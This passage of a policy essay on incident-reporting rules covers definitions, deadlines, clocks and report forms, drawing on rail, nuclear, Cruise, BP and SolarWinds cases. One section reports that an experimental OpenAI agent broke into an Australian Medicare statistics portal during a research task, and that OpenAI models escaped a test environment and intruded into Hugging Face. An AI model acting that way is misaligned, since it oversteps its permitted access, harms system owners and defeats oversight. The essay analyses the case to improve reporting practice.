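Some of the missing reports were honest mistakes. The accident form had a space for days lost, and the software classed an injury as reportable only if the number was above three, so it missed people on light duties. RSSB judged that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, but found no evidence that directors had ordered it. It relied on 81 interviews and a confidential reporting line, which did not give it a representative sample, so it could not measure what proportion was deliberate.

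The regulator spotted the problem by comparing major injuries with lost-time injuries. If the work stays the same, the ratio between them should stay fairly steady, but a lost-time injury such as a bad wrist is much easier to hide than a major one such as a broken leg. In 2005/06 there were about three lost-time injuries for every major one, and by early 2010 there was about one. Over the same period, the number of minor, non-reportable injuries per major injury rose from about 14 to 18. Directors had credited the falling accident rate to improvements such as better gloves and a ban on craft knives, but those should have reduced minor injuries too. Only lost-time injuries had fallen so sharply, which suggests that people were hiding them or classifying them as non-reportable. The regulator had mentioned the falling ratio in papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09, but it didn't ask for an analysis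 until April 2010.

RSSB's estimate depends on its assumption that the true ratio was between 2.7 and 3. The construction industry reported a ratio of about 2, and using that figure would roughly halve the estimate for infrastructure projects. Later data support a higher ratio. In mid-2010 Network Rail explained the rules again to staff and contractors, and the ratio on infrastructure projects rose from 0.6 to 2.5 within months. Across Network Rail, the share of minor injuries classed as reportable rose from 3.8% to 10.2%. Yet when the company reviewed five years of records, it added only 76 lost-time injuries to its published total, partly because the files lacked the necessary detail.

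From January 2011, the line manager and the injured worker both had to state whether the injury prevented any part of the worker's normal duties. Network Rail also removed injuries and injury-free days from the league table. It began monitoring the ratio at its 15 largest contractors and sharing it with the regulator. RSSB recommended that Network Rail keep measuring the accident rate but stop using it as a target. Later checks went further down the supply chain. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* covered sub-contractors and suppliers of labour, and for Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013) reviewers visited six contractors. However, the ratio is useful as a warning only if companies don't manipulate it, and a contractor that knows the regulator is watching the ratio can hide injuries in both categories.

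### Report first, retract later

The NRC bases its reporting requirements heavily on events that control-room staff can observe. For example, US nuclear plants must report when emergency cooling water enters the reactor, when the automatic shutdown system acts while the reactor is running, or when a radioactive release averages more than 20 times the permitted concentration over an hour. The rules name the safety systems they cover, so operators don't have to decide which ones are important. The rules also exempt actions that were part of a planned test. Staff don't need to know the cause of an event to make these reports, some of which are due within hours.

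A plant can retract a telephone report that turns out to be unnecessary if it gives sound reasons, and the NRC keeps both the report and the retraction in its database. In doubtful cases, a plant that may investigate first has a reason to stay silent, while one that must report first has to persuade the regulator that the event didn't count. Anyone can later check how often a plant has done this. The NRC keeps the written reports that follow in a separate database and deletes any that a plant cancels, so part of this record is lost.

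A plant must also report an event formally even if it has already discussed it with an NRC inspector. This rule guards against the kind of private understanding Southwest Airlines had with its local inspector.

The nuclear rules still require some judgement. Plants must report an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety", and the NRC suggests that they record who made the judgement, when and on what basis. This criterion has been hard to apply, and LaFlamme's 2024 supplement to the *Event Report Guidelines* covers nothing else.

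### When too many reports arrive

Observable triggers tend to be broad, so they bring in trivial reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, an industry with 100 harmful incidents a year could produce 30,000 near-miss reports. If each took half an hour to read, they would occupy eight or nine people full-time. Some reporters also file too much because they fear punishment for leaving something out, and a report of a failed alarm can then be hard to find among dozens about dripping valves.

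Rewarding people for the number of reports makes this worse. Network Rail's league table gave a point for each hazard removed, and RSSB heard of a case in which staff counted several discarded hypodermic needles in one area as separate hazards.

The nuclear industry has complained about the burden for years. In 2018 a petitioner asked the NRC to abolish immediate notification for everything short of an emergency. The NRC instead proposed to drop six requirements, reasoning that the events they cover matter little to safety, need no prompt action or come to its attention in other ways. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* estimated the net saving at about $3.7 million in present value, more of it for the agency than for the plants. That supports removing some triggers, but the sum is small when spread over every US commercial reactor and many years, so the burden can't have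 been very heavy.

Too few reports can be more worrying than too many. RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* (2012) says Network Rail had 1,200 near-miss reports in 2011, compared with about 35,000 a year at the oil company Shell. The companies differ in size and type of work, but Gareth Llewellyn, who was trying to change Network Rail's culture, took the comparison as a sign of how much it still had to change.

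Regulators can keep broad triggers and still reduce the reporting load by requiring prompt individual reports only for serious harm and a short list of events, and collecting the rest through a lighter scheme. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, because each misses incidents when used alone. But every extra tier adds a boundary, and reporters have a reason to classify incidents on the less demanding side of it, as happened with lost-time injuries on the railway.

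Shorter forms help too. Staff told RSSB that paperwork put them off reporting, and some complained about entering the same information on a second form. RSSB thought the effort of reporting should match the risk. The NRC lets a plant put related failures into one report if it finds them during a single activity, such as a test programme.

For the most minor incidents, a company could send a monthly count in each category instead of individual reports. The rail regulator needed only counts to see that something was wrong. But counts are only useful if everybody counts the same things. Dixon and Frase found that the two main public databases of AI incidents define and classify harm differently, which makes them difficult to compare.

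Raising the threshold is simpler but loses information. In 2011 Britain's workplace safety regulator was about to consult on raising the lost-time threshold from three days to seven. Workers off for that long already needed a doctor's note, so the change would have given a doctor outside the company a part in classifying injuries. But RSSB warned that the change would leave too few reported injuries to judge individual contractors and the separate parts of Network Rail.

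### A test for the wording

One way to check a definition is to imagine two people with opposite interests, such as the site manager and an injured worker, reading the same records. If they could reasonably disagree about whether the definition applies, whoever fills in the form will decide. The table applies this test to four of the definitions above.

| Definition | What they could dispute | A tighter version |
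|---|---|---|
| An event that significantly increases risk | How much is significant, and compared with what | Any listed alarm out of service for more than 24 hours |
| A spill above 500 litres | How much was on the ground | The level recorder passes the overfill mark |
| Unable to do the full range of normal duties for more than three days | What the worker could have done | Absent, or on different duties, for more than three days |
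| Damage of $1 million or more | Parts, wages and hourly rates | Any listed part needs replacing |

The same choice arises with the "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report.

A definition can pass this test and still be easy to avoid. "Absent for more than three days" leaves little to argue about, but a manager can get round it by bringing the worker in to answer phones. Rule-makers also need to consider what a reporter could do after the event to change its classification. The test works only if the records exist, which is another reason to require monitoring.

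No list will cover every kind of failure, so the rules still need a clause that relies on judgement. Rule-makers can make it easier to check whether that clause applies by requiring a report whenever an employee has written that an event may have increased the risk. The note would then trigger a report even if the manager and the worker disagreed about whether the employee was right. Managers would have a reason to discourage such notes, but a weaker one if the plant could easily retract mistaken reports.

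## Setting deadlines and deciding when the clock starts

Unless the rules set a deadline, the manager of the solvent plant can choose when to report even a clearly reportable event, and he has reasons to wait. The bypassed alarm may never be discovered. If discovery seems likely, he can send the notice on the Friday before a public holiday, when few people will read it. He can also use the time to consult lawyers, repair the alarm so that the company can announce the fault and the repair together, and agree on an account with his staff before an inspector speaks to them. Meanwhile, memories fade and the level recorder overwrites its old data.

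A company also loses little by waiting. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that it pays 2 if it reports and 10 if the regulator finds out first, and that the chance of discovery in any one week is 1%. A company that plans to wait a week before reporting expects to pay 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.08. The delay adds only 0.08 to what it expects to pay, and gives it a week to prepare. A charge of 0.1 for each day of delay would raise the added amount to about 0.77. A sudden cut-off works less well. A firm loses the EPA's discount if it discloses after 21 days, so it has little reason to hurry before then or to come forward afterwards.

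An operator can also have an honest reason to wait, since early facts are often wrong. He might wrongly blame a leaking valve, or his estimate of the volume could be out by half. A mistaken notice can send inspectors to the wrong tank or frighten the neighbours for nothing, and writing it takes someone away from the spill. But a manager who is stalling can give the same reason, so people must be able to meet the deadline before they understand what happened.

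### Reporting in stages

The usual solution is to split the report into a first notice, an update and a final report, as the FSB's format for financial firms does. The solvent plant's first notice could leave out the volume and the cause, because the regulator needs that notice mainly to decide whether anyone has to act at once.

The table compares three staged reporting schemes. The NRC's rules cover US power reactors. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 covers safety events in civil aviation. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health.

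| | US nuclear plants | EU aviation | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on the event | 72 hours for the employee, then 72 hours for the organisation | 24 hours |
| Update | At once if conditions at the plant worsen | Preliminary analysis within 30 days | Fuller notice within 72 hours, and more on request |
| Final report | 60 days | Three months, in principle | One month after the fuller notice |
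| Start of the clock | The event, for the first notice; its discovery, for the final report | Awareness of the event; for the analysis, the date of the employee's report | Awareness of a significant incident |

The first deadlines differ mainly because the recipients can do different things with the news. A damaged reactor may require an evacuation within hours, and a cybersecurity agency can warn other organisations about an attack the same day. Aviation authorities use most reports under Regulation 376/2014 to look for trends, which can wait a few days. (A separate regulation requires people to notify investigators of accidents and serious incidents without delay.)

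The aviation deadlines also run one after the other. If a mechanic takes 72 hours to tell the airline and the airline takes another 72 to tell the authority, the authority hears about the event six days after the mechanic noticed it, and nobody has missed a deadline. Each extra layer between the witness and the regulator can add more delay, so a scheme needs a limit on the total time as well as on each step.

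A company can still stall within a staged scheme by sending an almost empty first notice on time and then saying for months that its investigation is unfinished. A fixed date for the final report limits this. If an incident is still going on when the final report is due, NIS2 requires a progress report on that date and a final report within a month after the organisation has dealt with the incident.

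### What counts as awareness

A 24-hour deadline means little until the rules define when the 24 hours begin. The clock could start at first suspicion, when somebody in the organisation sees a sign that a reportable event may have happened; at reasonable belief, when a quick check has made the event probable; or at a confirmed finding, when an investigation has established what happened.

At the solvent plant, the operator found a tank overflowing at 02:25 on Tuesday and had heard no alarm. If suspicion starts the clock, the plant must notify the regulator by 02:25 on Wednesday. If the rule requires reasonable belief, and an electrician tests the alarm at 09:00 on Tuesday and finds it dead, the deadline moves to 09:00 on Wednesday. That difference is small only because somebody ordered the test promptly. If the company counts as aware only when it has confirmed from the maintenance log that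 the alarm was bypassed, the notice is due on Friday, because the log turned up on Thursday. If the company may first establish why nobody restored the alarm, it has six weeks.

The NRC's guidelines come close to starting the clock at suspicion for the 60-day written report. If a technician sees a problem and an engineer or supervisor reviews it only later, the 60 days run from when the technician saw it, so a plant can't gain time by delaying the review. European data protection authorities chose reasonable belief in their 2017 guidance on data breaches. They treat a company as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow it a short investigation first. This prevents some false alarms, but the company decides how quickly to investigate, and people can disagree about what counts as short.

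A rule based on confirmed findings gives the company the most control over the deadline, because the deadline can't arrive until the company finishes its own inquiry. A rule based on suspicion gives it the least control but produces more false alarms. If a company has 40 suspicions a year and ten turn out to be real, the regulator will receive 30 notices that the company later withdraws. At 15 minutes each, those take the regulator seven and a half hours a year, which seems a reasonable use of time to learn of the ten real incidents days or weeks sooner.

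### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model without all the safeguards it uses in its public products. The model was working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had asked it to use published statistics to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

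Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. (Many accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

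Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. After OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began to review its earlier training and testing for similar behaviour. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion internally. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

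The email had five paragraphs and ended with "Best". TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* reports that it began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability" that OpenAI had identified while reviewing its model's activity, and recommended that the agency investigate. OpenAI explained that the model had run commands on the server without a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information, or credentials such as passwords and access keys. It also offered a briefing.

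Staff at Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. They opened the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, and on Monday they began to test whether the vulnerability was real. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises.

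| Interval | Length | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (12 August) | 54 days | Late detection |
| Internal record to email (10 September) | 29 days | Late notice |
| Email to first reading (11 September) | 35.5 hours | Late handling |
| Email to the Signals Directorate (15 September) | 5 days | Late handling |
| Email to senior officials (19 September) | 9 days | Late handling |
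| Email to the agency's first contact with OpenAI (22 September) | 12 days | Late handling |

Senior officials therefore heard of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. Late detection accounts for 54 of those days, late notice for 29 and late handling for nine. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, so somebody there may have suspected it earlier, in which case part of the 54 days was late notice. But if OpenAI first noticed the intrusion in August, even a strict deadline running from awareness would have left more than half of the delay in place.

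Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mostly about OpenAI's conduct. He said the company had taken "way too long" to give notice and that it was also unacceptable to write to a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Ministers described the practical effects as minor.

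OpenAI told reporters that it had spent the time between discovering the incident and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts". It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

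This explanation has some merit. OpenAI was reviewing a huge number of test runs and had found activity at several Australian agencies. It also disclosed an intrusion that the government had not detected and might never have. But if OpenAI was waiting to get the facts right, it didn't fully succeed. Its 29 days of investigation produced only a five-paragraph email, which seems to have been wrong about something important. OpenAI's later statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia.

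Around the end of September, OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News' *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*. This suggests it could have sent a notice about Medicare in August, although the later case may have been simpler and the company was by then under intense public pressure.

The delay mattered even though the portal held only statistics. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server while the people running the server did not. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, a month is ample time for somebody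 else to find and use the same hole.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the intrusion when they met about a week before the email. Either Altman knew about it and missed an easy opportunity to warn the government, or OpenAI's security team had held the finding for several weeks and it had still not reached the person best placed to pass it on.

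### Starting the clock at suspicion

Under a 24-hour rule, whether OpenAI was late would have depended on how the rule defined awareness. If reasonable belief started the clock, the notice would have been due by 13 August at the latest. If suspicion started it, the notice would have been due a day after a reviewer first thought the activity looked wrong. But if only a confirmed finding started the clock, OpenAI could have argued that it finished confirming the facts in September and reported on time.

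OpenAI's statements leave open when it would notify an affected organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Nine days later, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but he did not commit to a timeline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The two statements are consistent if "confident" means sure that an incident happened. But if the company must also be sure what happened, it could wait another 29 days and still be following its policy.

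Suspicion is a state of mind, so a rule that starts the clock at suspicion needs to tie it to a record. Lehane said the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. A company can't notify a government about every automatic flag, so the clock could start when a person reviews a flag and doesn't dismiss it. That would give the company a reason to leave flags unread, so the clock should also start if nobody has reviewed a flag after, say, seven days.

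None of this would have helped while the evidence was in OpenAI's logs and no person or program was searching for it. To shorten the 54 days, a regulator would need to require monitoring, like the duty to review the bypass list at the solvent plant. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and flagged it for urgent staff review.

### Letting reporters correct early mistakes

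People will report incidents at the suspicion stage only if they face little penalty for honest mistakes. A company that risks a penalty for every wrong figure will have its lawyers check every figure, which will delay the first notice until the final report is due. NIS2 partly addresses this by providing that notification alone does not increase an organisation's liability. Australia's rapid review of the Medicare case recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting of AI safety incidents and explore protections for developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The protections would follow Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies give them about cyberattacks. The government accepted the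 recommendations in November but has not said how much time companies will have to report.

Letting companies correct notices without penalty could also reward a company for sending a reassuring first notice and fixing it after public interest has faded. A company should therefore lose this protection if it knew the truth when it wrote the notice, or if it learned the truth later and didn't pass it on within a day or so. Each correction should go to everybody who received the original and state what has changed. OpenAI's public statement in September includes the word "credentials", but only a reader who remembered the email would notice that it contradicted the earlier assurance.

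### Naming somebody to receive the notice

OpenAI could fairly say that it used an address the agency had published for reporting vulnerabilities. But the address was meant for outsiders who had spotted a weakness, and OpenAI was reporting that its own system had exploited one. Services Australia had a Cyber Security Operations Centre staffed around the clock, but the centre's staff did not join the investigation until the Monday night, more than four days after the email arrived.

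If sending a notice is enough to meet the deadline, an interested reporter can send it to an inbox that is rarely checked. US nuclear plants avoid this problem by telephoning an NRC operations centre that is always staffed. Other recipients of urgent notices can likewise publish a phone number and the name of the official on duty. The rules can then count a notice as delivered only when that official acknowledges it, and require the sender to call again if nobody has acknowledged it within a few hours.

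The recipient also needs deadlines. Under NIS2, the authority should reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible. With a similar rule, Services Australia would have been talking to OpenAI on 11 September instead of 22 September. The agency's difficulties predated this incident. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the national auditor had that year judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". Recipients can also have their own interest in timing. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

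### Recording a reason for each day of delay

Outsiders can't tell how much of the 29 days OpenAI spent checking facts and how much it spent deciding what to say. To make this clear, a company that hasn't sent its first notice within 24 hours of the first suspicion should log each day which question is still open, who is working on it and why the notice can't go out without the answer. An entry such as "repeating the model's steps to see whether it reached patient records" describes real work, but it isn't a reason to put off telling the agency that the company is looking. "Awaiting approval from communications" is an even weaker reason for delay.

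A company could copy "investigation continuing" into the log 29 times, but an inspector could compare the entries with the work recorded in the investigators' own files for those days. The entries have to carry the date they were written, in a system that doesn't allow later changes, because a log compiled afterwards is another account the company has had time to prepare. Writing an entry takes a few minutes a day, and a company can avoid it by sending the notice.

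Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. Staged reporting can serve both, since a government that prefers the analysis can set the first notice aside and wait. If the company instead spends a month on its analysis before reporting anything, a government that wanted early warning can't get that time back.

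## Specifying the contents so that omissions and slanted accounts show

A report can arrive on time and still leave the regulator with the wrong idea of what happened. Suppose the manager of the solvent plant files this one:

> Solvent was released from Tank 4 at about 02:10 on Tuesday, during a routine transfer. The operator on duty was not watching the level gauge. The pump was stopped at 02:25 and 450 litres was recovered from the containment area, which performed as designed. There were no injuries. The operator has been reminded to monitor levels. The company recognises that loss of a high-level alarm could make a release larger. Maintenance observations are under review.

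Every sentence in the manager's account is true, but most readers would conclude that a careless operator caused a small spill. The manager omits that the alarm was off. He puts the operator's inattention second and the maintenance last. The passive "was released" lets him avoid saying what failed, and "maintenance observations" is a bland label for a disabled safety device. He gives the volume recovered, which is under the 500-litre threshold, instead of the volume spilled. The sentence about losing an alarm is the hardest to catch because it looks candid but presents something that had already happened as a mere possibility.

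### The Cruise robotaxi crash

Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one.

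These details come from reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultants Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, so the dragging reflected worst on Cruise.

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders spent the night trying to correct this. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in an internal channel with 77 members that the car had moved again after the impact. Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report list this message as the first known mention of the dragging inside Cruise. More than 100 employees discussed the dragging at a 6:00 meeting, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. A 45-second video of the dragging had been ready since 2:14, but the system didn't alert anyone until 6:28.

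The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, asked before its briefing how the car had behaved "following impact". In Cruise's preparatory meeting, a senior lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case somebody asked about the movement, but otherwise planned to play the video without explaining it. The engineer showing the video had a poor internet connection at home, and NHTSA's staff did not see the dragging. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it. The table shows what Cruise told each audience on 3 October.

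| Audience | What Cruise said about the dragging | What its video showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | That the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact | A clip that ended before the dragging |
| NHTSA | Nothing | Playback failed or stopped early; Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nothing | Accounts differ; Cruise supplied the full video on 13 October |
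| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), by phone | Nothing | No video until 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Confirmed it when they asked | The full video, several times, without faults |

The statement to reporters was accurate for less than a tenth of a second. Cruise's communications staff wrote it before they knew about the dragging, but kept giving it out for hours afterwards. The phone call is also disputed. Cruise's employee recalled offering to show the video, and internal messages support him, but the analyst he spoke to swore that he made no such offer. A colleague of hers said in a sworn statement filed with the CPUC that Cruise had not offered it to them either.

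Cruise's written reports left out the dragging too. On its form, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and Cruise filed it about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. Reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody raised the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated there were no updates. It didn't write that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward", until 3 November, after GM had pressed for it. In its 19 October answers to the CPUC, Cruise had described the same movement as an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a safe stop.

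### Findings, criticism and penalties

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence to date did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and answered the city officials' questions, and a company hoping to hide the dragging would have been unlikely to do either. However, several people had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved when the DMV's staff did not notice the dragging.

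The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, even though GM's intervention led to the corrected report. Smith also thinks the firm was too gentle about Cruise's dealings with the press, since Cruise knowingly left a misleading public statement uncorrected. But he also objects to the shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", which leaves out the driver who hit her first and fled. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that California's regulators turned down calls for an independent investigation.

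The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, partly because of the omission. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise had first offered to pay $75,000. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid another $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of extra reporting. It also had to amend its reports on four other crashes, none of them severe.

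Federal prosecutors then charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility, paid $500,000 and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, but a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove what any particular employee intended. It does show that prosecutors can treat an omission as a false report, even when the regulator already has a video of the missing fact.

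The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, while Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million. Losing its permit probably hurt the company more than the fines did.

### BP's ceiling and the hypothetical hackers

A true number can mislead as well. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, BP told investors that its well was leaking an estimated "up to 5,000" barrels of oil a day. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2012), BP already had at least five estimates, calculations or sets of data pointing to a much higher flow. Its internal figures for the potential flow reached 146,000 barrels a day. A government group later estimated the actual flow at 52,700 to 62,200.

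BP could not have known the true flow rate in April, and its highest estimate was more than twice the later official one. But Khuzami (2012), then the SEC's head of enforcement, said in *Remarks During News Conference About Enforcement Actions Against BP* that 5,000 barrels a day was at or near the bottom of the range in many of BP's own analyses. By saying "up to" 5,000, BP presented a low estimate as a maximum. In May BP attributed the figure to a government agency, which had published it, but did not disclose its own higher estimates.

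A BP executive also told a congressional committee that 5,000 was the most accurate figure. Skadden's *BP's Settlement With DOJ* (2012) recounts that he described 60,000 as a hypothetical worst case that assumed equipment still on the well had been removed. The official estimated range for the actual flow, with that equipment in place, included 60,000.

BP alone produced the first estimate of the spill, 1,000 barrels, and The Huffington Post's *Department Of Justice Investigates BP For Faulty Oil Spill Estimates* (2011) reported that this figure made some responders complacent. BP denied deliberately understating the spill, arguing that a deep-sea leak was hard to measure and that the government shared responsibility for the early estimates. It paid $525 million to settle the SEC's charges. It also pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress and admitted withholding data that contradicted its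 public figure, according to the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. Officials may have slanted numbers too. The campaign group PEER complained that a government statement dropped the words "at least" and so presented a minimum of 12,000 to 19,000 barrels as a "best estimate".

In October 2024 the SEC penalised four technology companies for playing down a hack in their disclosures. The attackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software that many large organisations used. Unisys described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions linked to the hack in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya disclosed access to a "limited number" of emails but left out at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Unisys paid $4 million to settle, Avaya $1 million, and Check Point and Mimecast just under $1 million each,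 all without admitting or denying the findings.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented, arguing that the missing details would not have mattered to investors and that the SEC was second-guessing the victims of a crime. Their objection has some force for a filing meant for investors, but less for an incident report, whose reader needs to know what the attackers took.

### Building the form

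The first field should require the worst consequence known so far, in no more than two sentences. Cruise would have had to write something like "our car dragged an injured woman about 20 feet", with no room to start with the Nissan. If the consequence is a quantity, the field should require the lowest and highest estimates anyone in the organisation has made, with the basis for each. BP would then have had to report a much higher estimate alongside its figure of 5,000 barrels a day.

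The report should next give a timeline, with one column for when each event happened and another for when the organisation learned of it. The second column makes it harder to pass off a deliberate omission as ignorance. The rules should also specify where the timeline begins and ends, because some Cruise employees read NHTSA's instructions as covering only the collision itself. It could start when somebody last confirmed that the safeguards were working, and end when the danger was over. The solvent plant's timeline would then have to include the bypass.

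A separate field should list what the organisation doesn't know, who is finding out and by what date. It should distinguish "we looked and found nothing" from "we have not looked". In the Medicare email, for example, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the agency could learn little from this unless it knew where OpenAI had looked.

The reporter should also attach the raw records, especially those that equipment makes automatically, because outsiders can use them to check the account. But attachments can't replace a description, because readers can miss important facts in them. Cruise's video had nine panes, and investigators describe the dragging as visible in one of them. The city officials noticed that the car had moved again, but they had a good connection and watched the video up to half a dozen times. The reporter should therefore state the important facts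 in the report and note the minute or page where they appear in each attachment.

Facts should go in one field, and causes and blame in a later one. The Nissan driver was at fault, and this was relevant, but Cruise's staff gave it the attention that the dragging should have had. In the factual field, each sentence should name the person or device that acted, so "solvent was released" would not be allowed. NHTSA has required something similar of Cruise, which had to plan how to present facts so that they describe its driving system's role in a crash.

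The form should then ask about earlier similar events. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare one. Two weeks later NHTSA opened an investigation into four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians, two of which had appeared only on social media. A reporter should list every known failure of the same safeguard over a fixed period, such as three years, and say how it searched for them.

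A list of fields will always miss something, so one field should be open-ended, such as "What would the reader most want to know that you have not yet told them?" Cruise's team had already identified the most important question and drafted an answer to use if it came up. A reporter who leaves this field blank when its own meeting notes contain the answer will find the omission hard to explain.

### Signing the report and correcting it

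A signed statement that the signatory knows of no missing facts means little unless they have made enquiries. Cruise's paralegal could honestly have signed one. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve each report. The signatory should also list the records they read and the witnesses they consulted. At Cruise, a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and remote staff had apparently noticed the movement. Cruise did not interview the remote staff until more than a week later.

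The duty to correct needs equally careful wording. NHTSA's rules required a further update by the 15th of the month after any month in which a company received "material new or materially different information". A company that learned something on 1 October could therefore wait 45 days, until 15 November. Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed its first report, so its staff could also argue that they had nothing new to add. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates before filing the ten-day report. One answered that there were none, meaning only that he had no news of the woman's condition.

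The one-day limit suggested for correcting early notices would work better here, provided it starts when anyone responsible for the report learns of the error or omission, even if someone else in the organisation knew earlier. Journalists who received the original account should get the correction too. Cruise's leaders left their public statement unchanged partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October anyway. BP never corrected its filings, even after the government published its estimate.

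The table shows how the solvent report might look in this form, assuming a search of the plant's records found two earlier bypasses.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Worst known consequence | Tank 4 overflowed while its high-level alarm was off. Between 450 and 700 litres spilled inside the containment wall; nobody was hurt. |
| Timeline | Sunday, nine days before: a technician bypassed the alarm for maintenance, and nobody restored it. Tuesday 02:10: the tank overfilled. 02:25: the operator smelled solvent and stopped the pump. Thursday: the manager learned of the bypass from the maintenance log. |
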